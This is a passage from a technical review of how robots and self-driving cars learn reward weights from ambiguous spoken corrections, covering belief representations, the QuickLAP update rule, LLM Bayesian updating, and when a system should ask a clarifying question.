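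Dropping the covariance measurably worsened recommendations in at least one related task. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, simulated film viewers with hidden weights on eight film attributes. A system asked each viewer ten questions about which of two films they preferred, then recommended one of 40 films the viewer hadn't seen. One version kept a separate bell curve for each weight, with no covariances. The other kept a large set of sampled weight vectors, which can represent any relationship between the weights. The first version picked the viewer's best film 41% of the time, and the second 56%. The gap was smaller on a score for how highly the viewer would rank the recommended film (92.9 against 96.5 out of 100).

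The paper attributes the gap to the approximate belief. Using a separate bell curve for each weight leaves out the covariances and also restricts the shape of the belief, so the missing covariances may not explain the whole gap. The evidence was a set of error-free comparisons, each of which constrains several weights at once, so covariances probably matter more there than for a remark about one clearly named feature. They probably also matter more for a remark that could mean either of two features.

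### Sampling

A sampling method represents the belief as a collection of complete weight vectors, drawn in proportion to their probability. In the cone example, about 60% of the vectors would have a high cone weight and about 40% a high puddle weight, so the collection keeps both peaks and the correlation between the weights. The amount of computation depends on the number of vectors, not the number of possible readings.

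Samples can miss unlikely readings by chance. A sample of 50 vectors misses a 7%-probability reading about 3% of the time and a 1%-probability reading about 60% of the time. Unlike pruning, sampling doesn't always delete the same readings, but once a reading has no vectors left, later remarks can't restore it unless the system draws new ones.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) describes a system that learns from instructions and from rankings of possible behaviours. A driver might ask for a safe and scenic route and then say which of two routes is better. A language model reads the instructions several times at a nonzero temperature and proposes a weight vector each time. After every ranking, MAPLE samples a new collection of weight vectors that fits both the ranking and everything the person has said. It never builds a tree of joint readings, because it uses all the remarks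 together.

To combine the remarks with the rankings, MAPLE needs a probability for weight vectors that the language model didn't propose. It uses

$$P(\omega \mid F_l) = \exp\big(-\beta_l \cdot \text{average distance from } \omega \text{ to the proposed vectors}\big)$$

where $\omega$ is a weight vector, $F_l$ is everything the person has said and $\beta_l$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. This formula undoes much of the advantage of sampling. Suppose six of ten proposed vectors put a weight of 1.6 on the cone alone and four put it on the puddle alone. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the formula has a single peak at the cone reading, and a passenger who cares a little about both comes out as more likely than one who cares only about puddles. With cosine distance, which compares only the ratios between weights, the peak is at three parts cone to two parts puddle.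 Placing a small bump around each proposed vector and adding up the bumps would keep both peaks.

Mahmud and colleagues also tried asking the language model for a range for each weight. A set of ranges allows every combination of values inside them, so it can't express "one or the other" either. This method did worse than proposing whole vectors in both of their test environments, although they didn't test whether this limitation was the reason.

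In the route-planning test, with simulated people and ten route features, MAPLE predicted preferences correctly 85% to 88% of the time after five rankings, depending on the language model. A method that used only the rankings reached 79%. In a household grid world, most language models reduced the loss from wrong choices, but GPT-4o-mini raised it from 1.40 to 3.90. Mahmud and colleagues attribute this increase to badly wrong weights that the model inferred from certain instructions. Proposing several weight vectors doesn't protect against a misunderstanding that all of them share.

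### How QuickLAP updates the weights

QuickLAP keeps a single estimate of the weights instead of a list of possible interpretations of what the driver says. It assumes that the driver corrects the steering and speaks at the same time, and it combines three pieces of information about the change in each weight, $d_i = \theta_i - \theta_i^t$, where $\theta_i^t$ is the current estimate.

The steering correction comes first. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that people are more likely to make corrections that improve the reward and less likely to make corrections that take a lot of effort:

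$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\big(\theta^\top \Delta\Phi - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is how much the correction changed each feature, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. The effort term doesn't involve the weights, so the correction adds only $\Delta\Phi_i d_i$ to the log of the posterior.

The first language model call gives each feature a mask entry $\hat r_i$ of 1 or 0, which sets how far that feature's weight can move. The weight's prior variance is $\alpha(\hat r_i + \epsilon)$. With the published settings, $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the variance is about 1 for a feature marked 1 and $10^{-6}$ for a feature marked 0. The rule uses the precision $\Lambda_i$, the inverse of this variance.

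The second call returns a proposed shift $\mu_i$ and a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. QuickLAP treats the shift as a noisy measurement of $d_i$, with a variance that falls as confidence rises:

$$\sigma_i^2 = k^2\,\frac{(1-m_i)^2}{(\epsilon_{\text{var}}+m_i)^2}$$

The constant $k$ sets how much to distrust language in general, and $\epsilon_{\text{var}}$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adding the three pieces gives

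$$\log P = \Delta\Phi_i\, d_i - \frac{\Lambda_i d_i^2}{2} - \frac{(\mu_i - d_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \text{const.}$$

The best estimate is where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives the update rule:

$$d_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + 1} = (1-\kappa_i)\,\frac{\Delta\Phi_i}{\Lambda_i} + \kappa_i\,\mu_i, \qquad \kappa_i = \frac{1}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

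The second form of the rule is a weighted average. The correction alone would move the weight by $\Delta\Phi_i/\Lambda_i$, the words alone would move it by $\mu_i$, and $\kappa_i$ is the share given to the words. Suppose the feature is marked (so $\Lambda = 1$), the correction changed the feature by 1, the language model outputs a shift of 2, and $k = 1$.

| Confidence in the words | Variance of the language signal | Share given to the words | Change in the weight |
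|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 99% | 1.99 |

The confidence acts almost like a switch between the two signals. The paper's main text also gives a version of the variance formula without the squares, which would make the changes 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9. The experiments used $k = 1.2$, which gives the words slightly less influence and makes the change 1.41 at a confidence of 0.5. If the mask had left the feature unmarked, the weight would have changed by only three millionths at that confidence, even though the driver's steering had changed the feature.

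### What the collapsed mixture gives up

QuickLAP replaces the mixture over masks described earlier with the component for the single mask the language model returns. As Abi Nader and colleagues write, "we collapse this mixture to a conditional prior". The components are all centred on the current weights and differ only in which weights can move. If the mask leaves out the feature the driver meant, the words and the steering both lose their effect on its weight. If it marks both the cone and the puddle, as it may after a vague "Stay away!", both weights can move even if the driver meant only one.

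The best argument for keeping a single estimate of the weights is that the steering correction often settles which feature the driver meant. Suppose the driver swerves onto the wide route, which changes the cone feature by +0.4 and the puddle feature by −0.6. The language model marks both features and proposes a shift of 1 for each, with a confidence of 0.5. With $k = 1$, the cone's weight rises by (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 and the puddle's by (−0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.2, so the car favours the cone by a wide margin without keeping any alternative estimates. Such a system is also simple to implement and inspect, and with real drivers it did better than learning from steering alone.

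But the correction can show which feature the driver meant only if it affects the two features differently. If the cone and the puddle are on the same side of the road and the swerve raises both features by 0.4, both weights rise by 0.7. Keeping a record that the driver meant one or the other matters most in this case, and QuickLAP cannot store that.

Speed is a weaker argument for using a single mask. In Abi Nader and colleagues' studies, each intervention took about a second to record, one to two seconds to transcribe, and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of the two language model calls. The update is a few multiplications per feature, so running it for six masks instead of one would add almost nothing to a wait of roughly three to six seconds. Averaging over masks would also need a probability for each one, which the first prompt doesn't provide because it requires a score of exactly 0 or 1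 for each feature. The second prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, requires a shift for every feature and doesn't mention the mask, so a crude version of the averaging might not need any extra calls.

QuickLAP's cap on weight shifts can make a misreading hard to reverse, even though its estimate doesn't become harder to change over time. The cap limits each shift to five times the change in the feature that the steering caused. Suppose a misreading has raised the puddle's weight by 1.6, and the driver now says "puddles don't matter" while steering straight ahead. The steering doesn't change the puddle feature, so the cap reduces the shift to zero. If the driver also steers slightly closer to the puddle, lowering the feature by 0.1, each such remark can lower the weight by about 0.5, and three of them would undo most of the mistake.

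### Letting a language model read the whole conversation

A car could also skip the explicit belief, give a language model the full transcript, and ask what the passenger wants or which route to take. Any inference then happens inside the model's network. This can help with ambiguous speech. The model doesn't need a list of features, so it can respond to a passenger who is worried about a roadworker. It can also recognize a repeated complaint as a repetition, and reinterpret an early remark when the passenger later says "no, I meant the puddle", without anyone having to store the alternative readings in advance.

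Language models may not combine evidence properly over a long conversation. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes putting the history in the prompt as a natural way to update a model's beliefs that takes little compute, but finds that the resulting beliefs are often inconsistent with the user's earlier answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs about an opponent with the updates Bayes' rule prescribes, using three games, including a form of poker. The models' updates moved further from Bayes' rule as the interaction went on. This drift would matter here because a passenger's remarks accumulate over many journeys.

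The errors also go in both directions. In *BayesBench* (2026), models inferred a user's type from a series of film ratings. Smaller models updated too little, and larger ones could update too much when the evidence was lopsided. All of them did worse than an explicit Bayesian calculation, although the larger models recovered a good deal of the structure. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

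That post describes *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the outputs of an explicit Bayesian assistant. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained models more closely. In the task, a simulated customer has hidden weights on four flight features. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the customer preferred. The explicit Bayesian assistant applies Bayes' rule to a fixed set of possible weights.

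Without training, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters recommended the same flight as the explicit assistant about a third of the time, which is chance. A version trained on the flights customers preferred matched the explicit assistant 69% of the time, and a version trained on the explicit assistant's recommendations matched it 84% of the time. The explicit assistant's early recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they are the best guesses the evidence allows. Training on them may teach a model to make such guesses, whereas the customer's true choice reflects information the model doesn't have yet.

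The training also made the model's uncertainty correlate better with the explicit assistant's (0.61, compared with 0.30 after training on true choices). The trained models still put more probability on their top-ranked flight than the explicit assistant did. A reward learner with the same overconfidence would make a milder form of the single-parse mistake.

In Li, Chang and Garcia's comparison with untrained models on the film task, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 50.4 out of 100, about the same as a random recommendation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest language model in the benchmark's published results, scored 84.3, and the two explicit Bayesian systems scored 92.9 and 96.5.

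They then trained the Llama model to imitate the explicit systems. When trained only to copy the questions and recommendations of the system with separate bell curves, it found the viewer's best film 8.5% of the time. When also trained to write down its estimate of the weights before recommending a film, it succeeded 34.5% of the time, close to the 41% of the system it was copying. Applying Bayes' rule to the transcripts of the version without written estimates recovered much of the lost performance, so that version had asked useful questions and its main weakness was in combining the answers.

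These results favour an explicit belief, but the tasks suited that approach. The evidence consisted of choices, comparisons and ratings, for which the explicit system has a good formula. No task included an ambiguous remark like "stay away from that", for which the explicit system would itself need a language model to list the possible meanings and give each a probability. Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may combine evidence better.

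A mixed design seems more promising than either extreme. *Where and What* (2026), on conversational shopping assistants, observes that language models often struggle to separate a person's preferences from the surface of a conversation. In its system, a language model first turns the dialogue into structured records of what the person asked for, and a Bayesian step then scores each item in the scene by reasoning backwards from the person's behaviour. The system approximates the Bayesian update by giving the model the history of records each time instead of storing its belief as numbers, so it could suffer from the same drift.

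A car could instead ask the language model only about the newest remark and store the belief itself, either as a merged Gaussian with its covariance or as a few hundred readings. The arithmetic would then be exact or nearly exact, and a misreading would be only one of several possibilities, which later remarks could make less likely. However, the language model would no longer reread old remarks in light of new ones, so a correction such as "no, I meant the puddle" would help only if the car had kept the puddle reading or a covariance that links the two weights.

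## When to ask the speaker for confirmation

The car could ask the passenger what they meant by "stay away from that." It can manage without an answer by averaging over both readings. An answer might still improve its driving, but asking takes time and interrupts the passenger.

The car should ask when the value of asking exceeds the cost of the question. The value of asking is the expected improvement in behaviour from hearing the answer, before subtracting the cost. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

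$$V(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\, \max_\xi\, \bar\theta_y^\top \Phi(\xi) \;-\; \max_\xi\, \bar\theta^\top \Phi(\xi)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the car's current mean for the weights and $\bar\theta_y$ is the mean it would have after hearing answer $y$. The second term is the expected score of the best plan the car could choose now. The first is the score it can expect if it hears the answer and then chooses. The value is never negative, because the car can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

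### What an answer is worth

After the first remark, the car assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cone reading and 0.4 to the puddle reading. The cone reading has weights of 1.6 for the cone and 0 for the puddle, and the puddle reading has the reverse. Suppose the car can choose among three plans. Plan A stays well clear of the cone, plan B stays well clear of the puddle, and plan C keeps a fair distance from both.

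| Plan | Cone feature | Puddle feature | Score if the passenger meant the cone | Score if the passenger meant the puddle | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Software that assumed the cone reading would choose plan A, with a predicted score of 1.6 but an actual average of 0.96. Software that averaged over the readings would choose plan C, which scores 1.28 under either reading. If the car asks and the answer is always right, it can choose A or B accordingly and score 1.6, so asking adds 0.32 to the score of plan C.

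If plan C is unavailable, perhaps because the road is too narrow, the car's best guess is plan A, and asking is worth 1.6 − 0.96 = 0.64. That is twice what asking is worth when plan C is available, although the car is no less sure what the passenger meant.

Answers can also be wrong, because a passenger may mishear the question or the software may transcribe the answer incorrectly. If answers are right 90% of the time, the car receives "the cone" 58% of the time, which raises the probability of the cone reading to 93%. It receives "the puddle" the other 42% of the time, which raises the probability of the puddle reading to 86%. Following the answer then scores 1.44 on average. Asking raises the average score by 0.48 without plan C, but by only 0.16 with it.

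A car that updates its reward weights using only one parse of what the speaker said treats that reading as certain. It therefore expects no answer to change its plan and assigns zero value to asking for confirmation.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor trigger

If the road is instead wide enough for plan C to score 1 on both features, the plan scores 1.6 under either reading, and the passenger's answer would not improve the car's choice. The car is still very unsure what the passenger meant, with an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a maximum of 1 bit for two readings.

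A question can also be valuable when the car is fairly sure. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the passenger meant the cone, with a weight of 1.6, and a 5% chance that they meant some broken glass, with a weight of 20. One route avoids only the cone and the other only the glass. Without an answer, the car avoids the cone, for an expected reward of 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52. A perfect answer raises the expected reward to 1.52 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.52, so asking is worth 1.00, more than in any of the earlier cases.

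| Situation | Uncertainty about the reading | Value of asking | Ask if a question costs 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone or puddle, plans A and B only | 0.97 bits | 0.64 | Yes |
| Cone or puddle, plan C scores 0.8 on both | 0.97 bits | 0.32 | No |
| Cone or puddle, plan C scores 1 on both | 0.97 bits | 0 | No |
| Cone or broken glass, no compromise route | 0.29 bits | 1.00 | Yes |

No uncertainty threshold gives the right decision in all four rows. Any threshold that makes the learner ask in the first row also makes it ask in the second and third, and a threshold low enough to make it ask in the broken-glass case makes it ask every time.

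The value of asking is harder to compute, and two of its inputs are unreliable. One is the scale of the reward. Doubling every weight doesn't change which plan the car chooses, but it doubles the value of asking, so an engineer has to set the penalty for asking on the same scale as the weights. The error measure that Abi Nader and colleagues used ignores this scale, so a system could do very well on it and still ask far too often or too rarely.

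The probabilities are the other unreliable input. With only plans A and B, a perfect answer is worth 1.6 times the chance that the leading reading is wrong. In the puzzle game of Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's token probabilities were overconfident, at 97% against an accuracy of 53%. If the car's probabilities were as overconfident, it would estimate the question's value at 0.05 when the true value is 0.75, and it would hardly ever ask.

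### When the answer changes the weights

If a robot asks which bottle to fetch, the answer is useful for one trip. An answer about reward weights stays useful, because the car will use those weights at every later construction site. If asking is justified only when the answer is worth more than 0.5, an answer worth 0.32 per site justifies asking for two sites but not for one. Over twenty similar sites, it would be worth 6.4.

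That figure is too high if the passenger is likely to resolve the ambiguity without being asked, as they largely did with their second ambiguous remark in the earlier example. Suppose there is a 25% chance after each site that the passenger says something that resolves it. The answer then helps the car at about four sites on average, and the question is worth about 1.28.

How soon the car gets evidence without asking depends partly on how it drives. Under plan C, it keeps a reasonable distance from both obstacles, so the passenger has little reason to say anything and the ambiguity may persist for weeks. Under plan A, a passenger who meant the puddle will probably object the first time the car splashes through it. Plan C is a safer compromise at each site, but the car learns less from it, which is a reason to ask sooner if the car plans to keep using plan C.

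The car can also delay the question. At 50 km/h it travels about 70 metres during a five-second exchange, so the answer may come after it has passed the cone. It could take plan C at the first site and ask at the next red light, when the passenger is less likely to mind. It would lose 0.32 once but still benefit from the answer at later sites, provided it has stored both readings.

### Rules that robots use

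MIGU, the system that interprets speech and pointing together, uses a simple version of the value of asking. Lu and colleagues give the robot a reward $R$ for acting on the right object and nothing for acting on the wrong one, so acting immediately is worth $R$ times the probability of the leading candidate. The robot can ask yes/no questions about attributes such as colour, size or position. A vision-language model marks which candidates have each attribute, and the robot considers only attributes that split the candidates and that the person hasn't already mentioned. It asks the best question if the expected reward after asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the expected reward of acting immediately. It can ask only once, and the calculation assumes that the answer is correct.

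A yes/no question divides the candidates into two groups, and after the answer the robot picks the most probable candidate in the group that remains. In one of the groups, that is the candidate it would have picked without asking. The question is therefore worth $R$ times the probability of the leading candidate in the other group. If all questions carry the same penalty, the best question is any that separates the two most probable candidates.

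In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the instruction could have referred to several bottles, and the two most likely had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. After the robot drops the others and rescales, these become 0.57 and 0.43, so a question that tells them apart is worth 0.43$R$. The robot asked, then used the answer to plan its grasp.

Lu and colleagues tested the rule on eight tasks with a wheeled humanoid robot, running each three times. Planning succeeded in 20 of 24 runs (83.3%) without questions and 22 of 24 (91.7%) with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

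The all-or-nothing reward suits fetching, because a robot can't partly fetch each bottle. A driving robot that used this reward would value the cone-or-puddle question at 0.64 whether or not plan C existed. MIGU keeps only the candidates that make up 90% of the belief, which in the broken-glass case would leave just the cone, so the robot would have nothing to ask about.

Other systems ask whenever a conformal set, which contains the right option with a chosen probability, has more than one member. KnowNo, introduced in 2023, did this for plans that a language model writes in natural language. Later systems have tried to distinguish the reasons they cannot proceed. CLARA, for example, sorts commands into clear, ambiguous and infeasible before deciding whether to speak to the user.

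Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Their robot first samples ten possible movements from its control policy and predicts how each would turn out. One vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, and another scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. A conformal set built from these scores determines what happens next:

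- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the person to clarify, rewrites the instruction using the answer and checks again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide it by hand, and learns from the correction.

The last case resembles the missing-feature hypothesis, since no amount of clarifying will help a robot that can't do what the person wants.

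Yuan and colleagues also average over possible meanings before they build the set. Given "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the vision-language model first lists what the person might intend (the left hole or the right one), with a probability for each. It then scores the options under each intention, and the system averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities. This matters most when all ten sampled movements go to the right-hand hole. When prompted directly, the model strongly favours that hole, but the averaged score gives some probability to "none of the above", because the person may be left-handed.

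This scoring method reached its 85% target while asking less often than the alternatives. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it classify almost everything as ambiguous, so the robot asked nearly every time. When the task was to put a cup into one of two bins, choosing movements with an uncalibrated model raised success by 45% on clear instructions but by only 15% on ambiguous ones. Using calibrated sets and asking questions raised success on the ambiguous instructions by another 15%. There were only 20 instructions of each kind, so a few trials account for these differences.

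Using a conformal set to decide when to ask has the same weakness as using an entropy threshold. With a probability cut-off of 0.15, the set contains both the cone and the puddle in the first three rows of the table above and only the cone in the fourth, so the robot would ask even when plan C satisfies everyone and would not ask about the glass. But the rule needs no reward scale or penalty for asking, and its guarantee holds even when the language model's probabilities are poor. These are considerable advantages when the robot has no trustworthy weights yet. It might be sensible to use the conformal set to choose which readings to take seriously and the value of asking to decide whether to ask, with an exception for unlikely readings that would be very harmful to miss.

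### What to ask

With only two readings, "Did you mean the cone?" and "Did you mean the cone or the puddle?" are equally informative, but they differ when there are more. Suppose the leading reading has a probability of 0.5 and ten others have 0.05 each. The best yes/no question is worth only 0.05$R$, because ruling out the leading reading still leaves ten equally likely ones. "What should I stay away from?" is worth 0.5$R$, provided the car understands the reply. An open question can also reveal something the car has no feature for, such as a worker behind the cone, whereas a passenger asked to choose between the cone and the puddle might just say "the cone".

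Insisting on yes or no can also waste the passenger's time. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, Liu and Yang (2026) compared ways for a camera-equipped robot arm to find the object a person wanted. In one method, the robot described one candidate at a time by its appearance and asked the person to confirm it. In one trial, the person answered by naming the medicine they wanted, but the robot ignored the name and repeated its yes/no question. The person had to say "yes" to get the right box.

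Liu and Yang mainly address a different kind of unnecessary question, one the robot could answer itself by looking at the scene again. In their system, a vision-language model chooses whether to move the camera, ask a question or pick an object. They ran each of four methods once in each of nine scenes, for 36 trials, so the results are demonstrations more than measurements. In five scenes the target was in view, but the detail that identified it was blocked or otherwise hard to see, such as print too small to read. The method that could move the camera succeeded in all five, as did the methods that asked questions from a fixed viewpoint. The method that could neither move nor ask succeeded in only two. In two other scenes the target was out of view, and only the method that could move the camera found it.

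A car could use the same distinction. If it isn't sure whether the dark patch ahead is a puddle or a shadow, it should use its sensors. If it sees both the cone and the puddle clearly but doesn't know which one the passenger meant, it should ask the passenger, because its sensors can't settle that.

The car could show the passenger two routes and ask which is better. If the passenger prefers the wide route from the earlier example to the close one, the cone's weight must be more than 1.5 times the puddle's. The car could not learn this from the answer "I meant the cone."

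*Asking Smarter Questions* combines the two by asking the person to compare two paths and naming the feature to focus on. The robot first uses earlier demonstrations to sort its features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and pushes the weights of the third towards zero. It then picks the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative about the weights and says, for example, "I'm uncertain about how to handle distance to the human. Please focus on this when comparing."

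In simulation, correcting the starting belief in this way improved the learned reward by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. Naming the feature helped at first, but performance later declined when only one feature was poorly taught. If people attend only to distance from the human, their answers don't provide information about how to balance that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant in the user study similarly wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

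The selection rule measures how much a question would reveal about the weights, which isn't the same as the value of asking it. The rule would select a question that settles the cone-or-puddle ambiguity even on a road where the answer matters little because plan C scores 1 on both features. However, information about the weights may be useful on later roads that the car can't foresee.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for more demonstrations when it thinks some features were poorly taught. If a person cares about a feature and attends to it, its value barely changes from one demonstration to the next. If the value varies a lot, either the person doesn't care about the feature or they were too busy with something else. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what it would expect in each case, using simulated demonstrations as a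 reference, and works out the most probable set of poorly taught features. It names them in its request, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm carrying a mug. In one condition, the robot only asked for more demonstrations. In the second, it first performed the task as it understood it, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. Learning from the new demonstrations improved the reward only when the robot had named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set. In the other two conditions, the reward got worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

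Much of the improvement seems to have come from the robot knowing what the new demonstrations referred to. When it named a feature, it could assume that the demonstrations were about that feature and weight them accordingly. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. By asking about a particular feature, the robot had largely determined which feature the reply would be about.

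The study has two limits. Merker and colleagues chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and they had told participants about all four objectives in advance. A robot that asks about the wrong feature would also weight the reply wrongly. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports a related problem in simulation. When the robot wrongly concluded that someone had taught a feature poorly, it discarded good information and started with a worse reward, until enough answers had replaced the lost information.

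### What questions cost people

Answering a question takes less physical effort than giving a demonstration. *Asking Smarter Questions* compared its participants with those of Merker and colleagues on a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing between paths and 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, but with twelve people in each group, this difference wasn't statistically significant.

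Naming the feature made choices easier to answer and lowered the workload of answering them, but it didn't lower the workload of giving demonstrations. Participants didn't clearly prefer it in either study. In Merker and colleagues' study, five of the twelve preferred hearing which feature the robot was unsure about, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Some people liked knowing where to direct their effort, while others found it easier to correct a path they could see.

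We can learn little from these figures about how a passenger would react to being interrupted. Participants in the *Asking Smarter Questions* study answered 80 questions each, but they had come to a laboratory to do so. A passenger has other things to do and would surely find the tenth question of a journey more annoying than the first.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a way to put a price on questions. PACT is a household robot that decides, before each piece of help, whether to ask what the person is trying to do or what they need. It stores the answers and uses them on later days. He and colleagues score it by its clarification utility:

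$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A robot that never asks and is right 60% of the time scores 0.60. If it asks on one step in five, it has to be right 72% of the time to reach the same score.

A question raises $U$ only if it adds more than $U$ correct steps. For a robot with a $U$ of 0.60, a question that settles a 60–40 ambiguity adds 0.4 correct steps, so it lowers the score unless the answer also helps later. This threshold rises as the robot improves, which is hard to justify because people don't find a question more annoying when the robot is usually right. He and colleagues acknowledge a simpler limitation, that the metric penalizes questions about someone's general aim and questions about a specific task equally.

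In a study of simulated households, robots that asked questions generally did better than robots that only guessed, but asking more didn't reliably make them more helpful. A version that learned when to ask from a few examples was accurate and asked most often. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, or trained to treat asking as deferring to the person, were also accurate and asked less. The learned versions tended to ask when they were uncertain and to rely on stored history once it had become informative, as one would expect if answers stay useful across days. Because the people were simulated, the study shows how to ask fewer questions but not how many a person would tolerate.

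### How often language models ask

Current models seldom ask for clarification when left to decide for themselves. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed recorded turns from their puzzle game with pictures of the board, GPT-5 asked on 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. With written descriptions, the rates were 23.8%, 8.8% and 1.6%. The questions were good, and almost all named the piece causing confusion.

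The questions were less well timed. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns that the original player, GPT-4.1, had got wrong and on 11.1% of those it had got right. So it asked more often where a question would have helped, but it did not ask on most of the difficult turns. With written descriptions, the difference disappeared. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked too rarely to judge their timing.

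The models also held back more for some kinds of ambiguity than for others. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the two newer models became less likely to place a piece, by about 24 percentage points per step, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1. When they added similar pieces instead, the models mostly kept placing them. A car that relied on such a model to decide when to ask might ask after "be careful" but not after "stay away from that", where the ambiguity comes from the scene.

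An engineer could instead make the model ask whenever its stated uncertainty is high. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which flags a turn if the entropy of the model's belief is above its median. Depending on the model, the rule caught 57% to 68% of wrong placements, but it also flagged 41% to 48% of correct ones. The problem is in the model's probabilities, so it would also affect a rule based on the value of asking.

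Poorly aimed doubt can do harm. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the game and asked whether they would accept the model's move. The participants knew which piece the model should have picked, but in most conditions they couldn't see which one it had picked. They differed in what the model told them:

| What participants received | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
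|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message plus a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, plus an expression of doubt whenever the model's entropy was high | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

In the third row, the researchers used their knowledge of which moves were wrong to decide where to place the doubt. In the fourth, the model's own uncertainty determined where it went. Compared with the description alone, the fourth approach helped people avoid a few more wrong moves but made them reject many more correct ones.

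Describing the chosen piece removed more than a quarter of the accepted errors without reducing correct moves or requiring a question. A car could do the same by saying "giving the cone more room" as it moves over, so that the passenger would need to respond only if they had meant the puddle. The participants were judging recordings and had been asked to pay attention, so a passenger looking at a phone would probably catch fewer mistakes. Silence after the announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the car interpreted the passenger correctly.

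## How much protection real users get from these models

QuickLAP provides the best evidence on whether hedging helps real people. It relies on a driver's words when the language model is confident about them and on the steering correction when it isn't. Abi Nader and colleagues tested it with simulated drivers, then 12 expert users, then 15 non-experts. It reduced the error in all three tests, but by much less for the non-experts than for the simulated drivers. The researchers don't report how often the system misread a remark, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from protection against misgrounding.

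### Simulated drivers

With each steering correction, the simulated driver made one of six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." The errors below measure how far the learned weights were from the true ones after four corrections. A similar test used a simulated robot arm carrying an object past an obstacle, with remarks including "Go left" and "AHH!"

The table compares three learners. One uses the corrections alone. Another also uses the language model's feature mask to decide which weights a correction can change. The full QuickLAP adds the weight shifts the language model proposes.

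| Scene | Corrections only | Corrections and mask | Full QuickLAP | Reduction from corrections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

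The paper's abstract reports an error reduction of over 70%, but this holds only in the two simplest driving scenes. Averaged over all four scenes, QuickLAP's error is 59% lower than that of corrections alone. The cone-and-puddle result, the best of the five, has a reported standard error of 0.109, which is larger than its mean. That is impossible for numbers that can't be negative, so either the figure or its label is wrong.

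In these simulations, the language-only version of QuickLAP had almost the same error as the full system. This version leaves the correction out of the update but still shows it to the language model. Abi Nader and colleagues explain that their simulated remarks corresponded directly to features, which made the remarks easy for the language model to interpret.

The results for individual phrasings suggest that the task was very easy. With corrections and the mask, the error in the driving scenes was 0.3687 for five of the six phrasings and 0.3870 for the sixth, "Be careful." The language model almost certainly returned the same masks for "Watch out for that thing" as for "Steer clear of the cone." It could do so because its prompt listed how much the correction had changed each feature, and the simulated driver always swerved exactly as someone worried about cones should. These simulations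 therefore contained few misreadings that a system could protect users from.

### Drivers at a steering wheel

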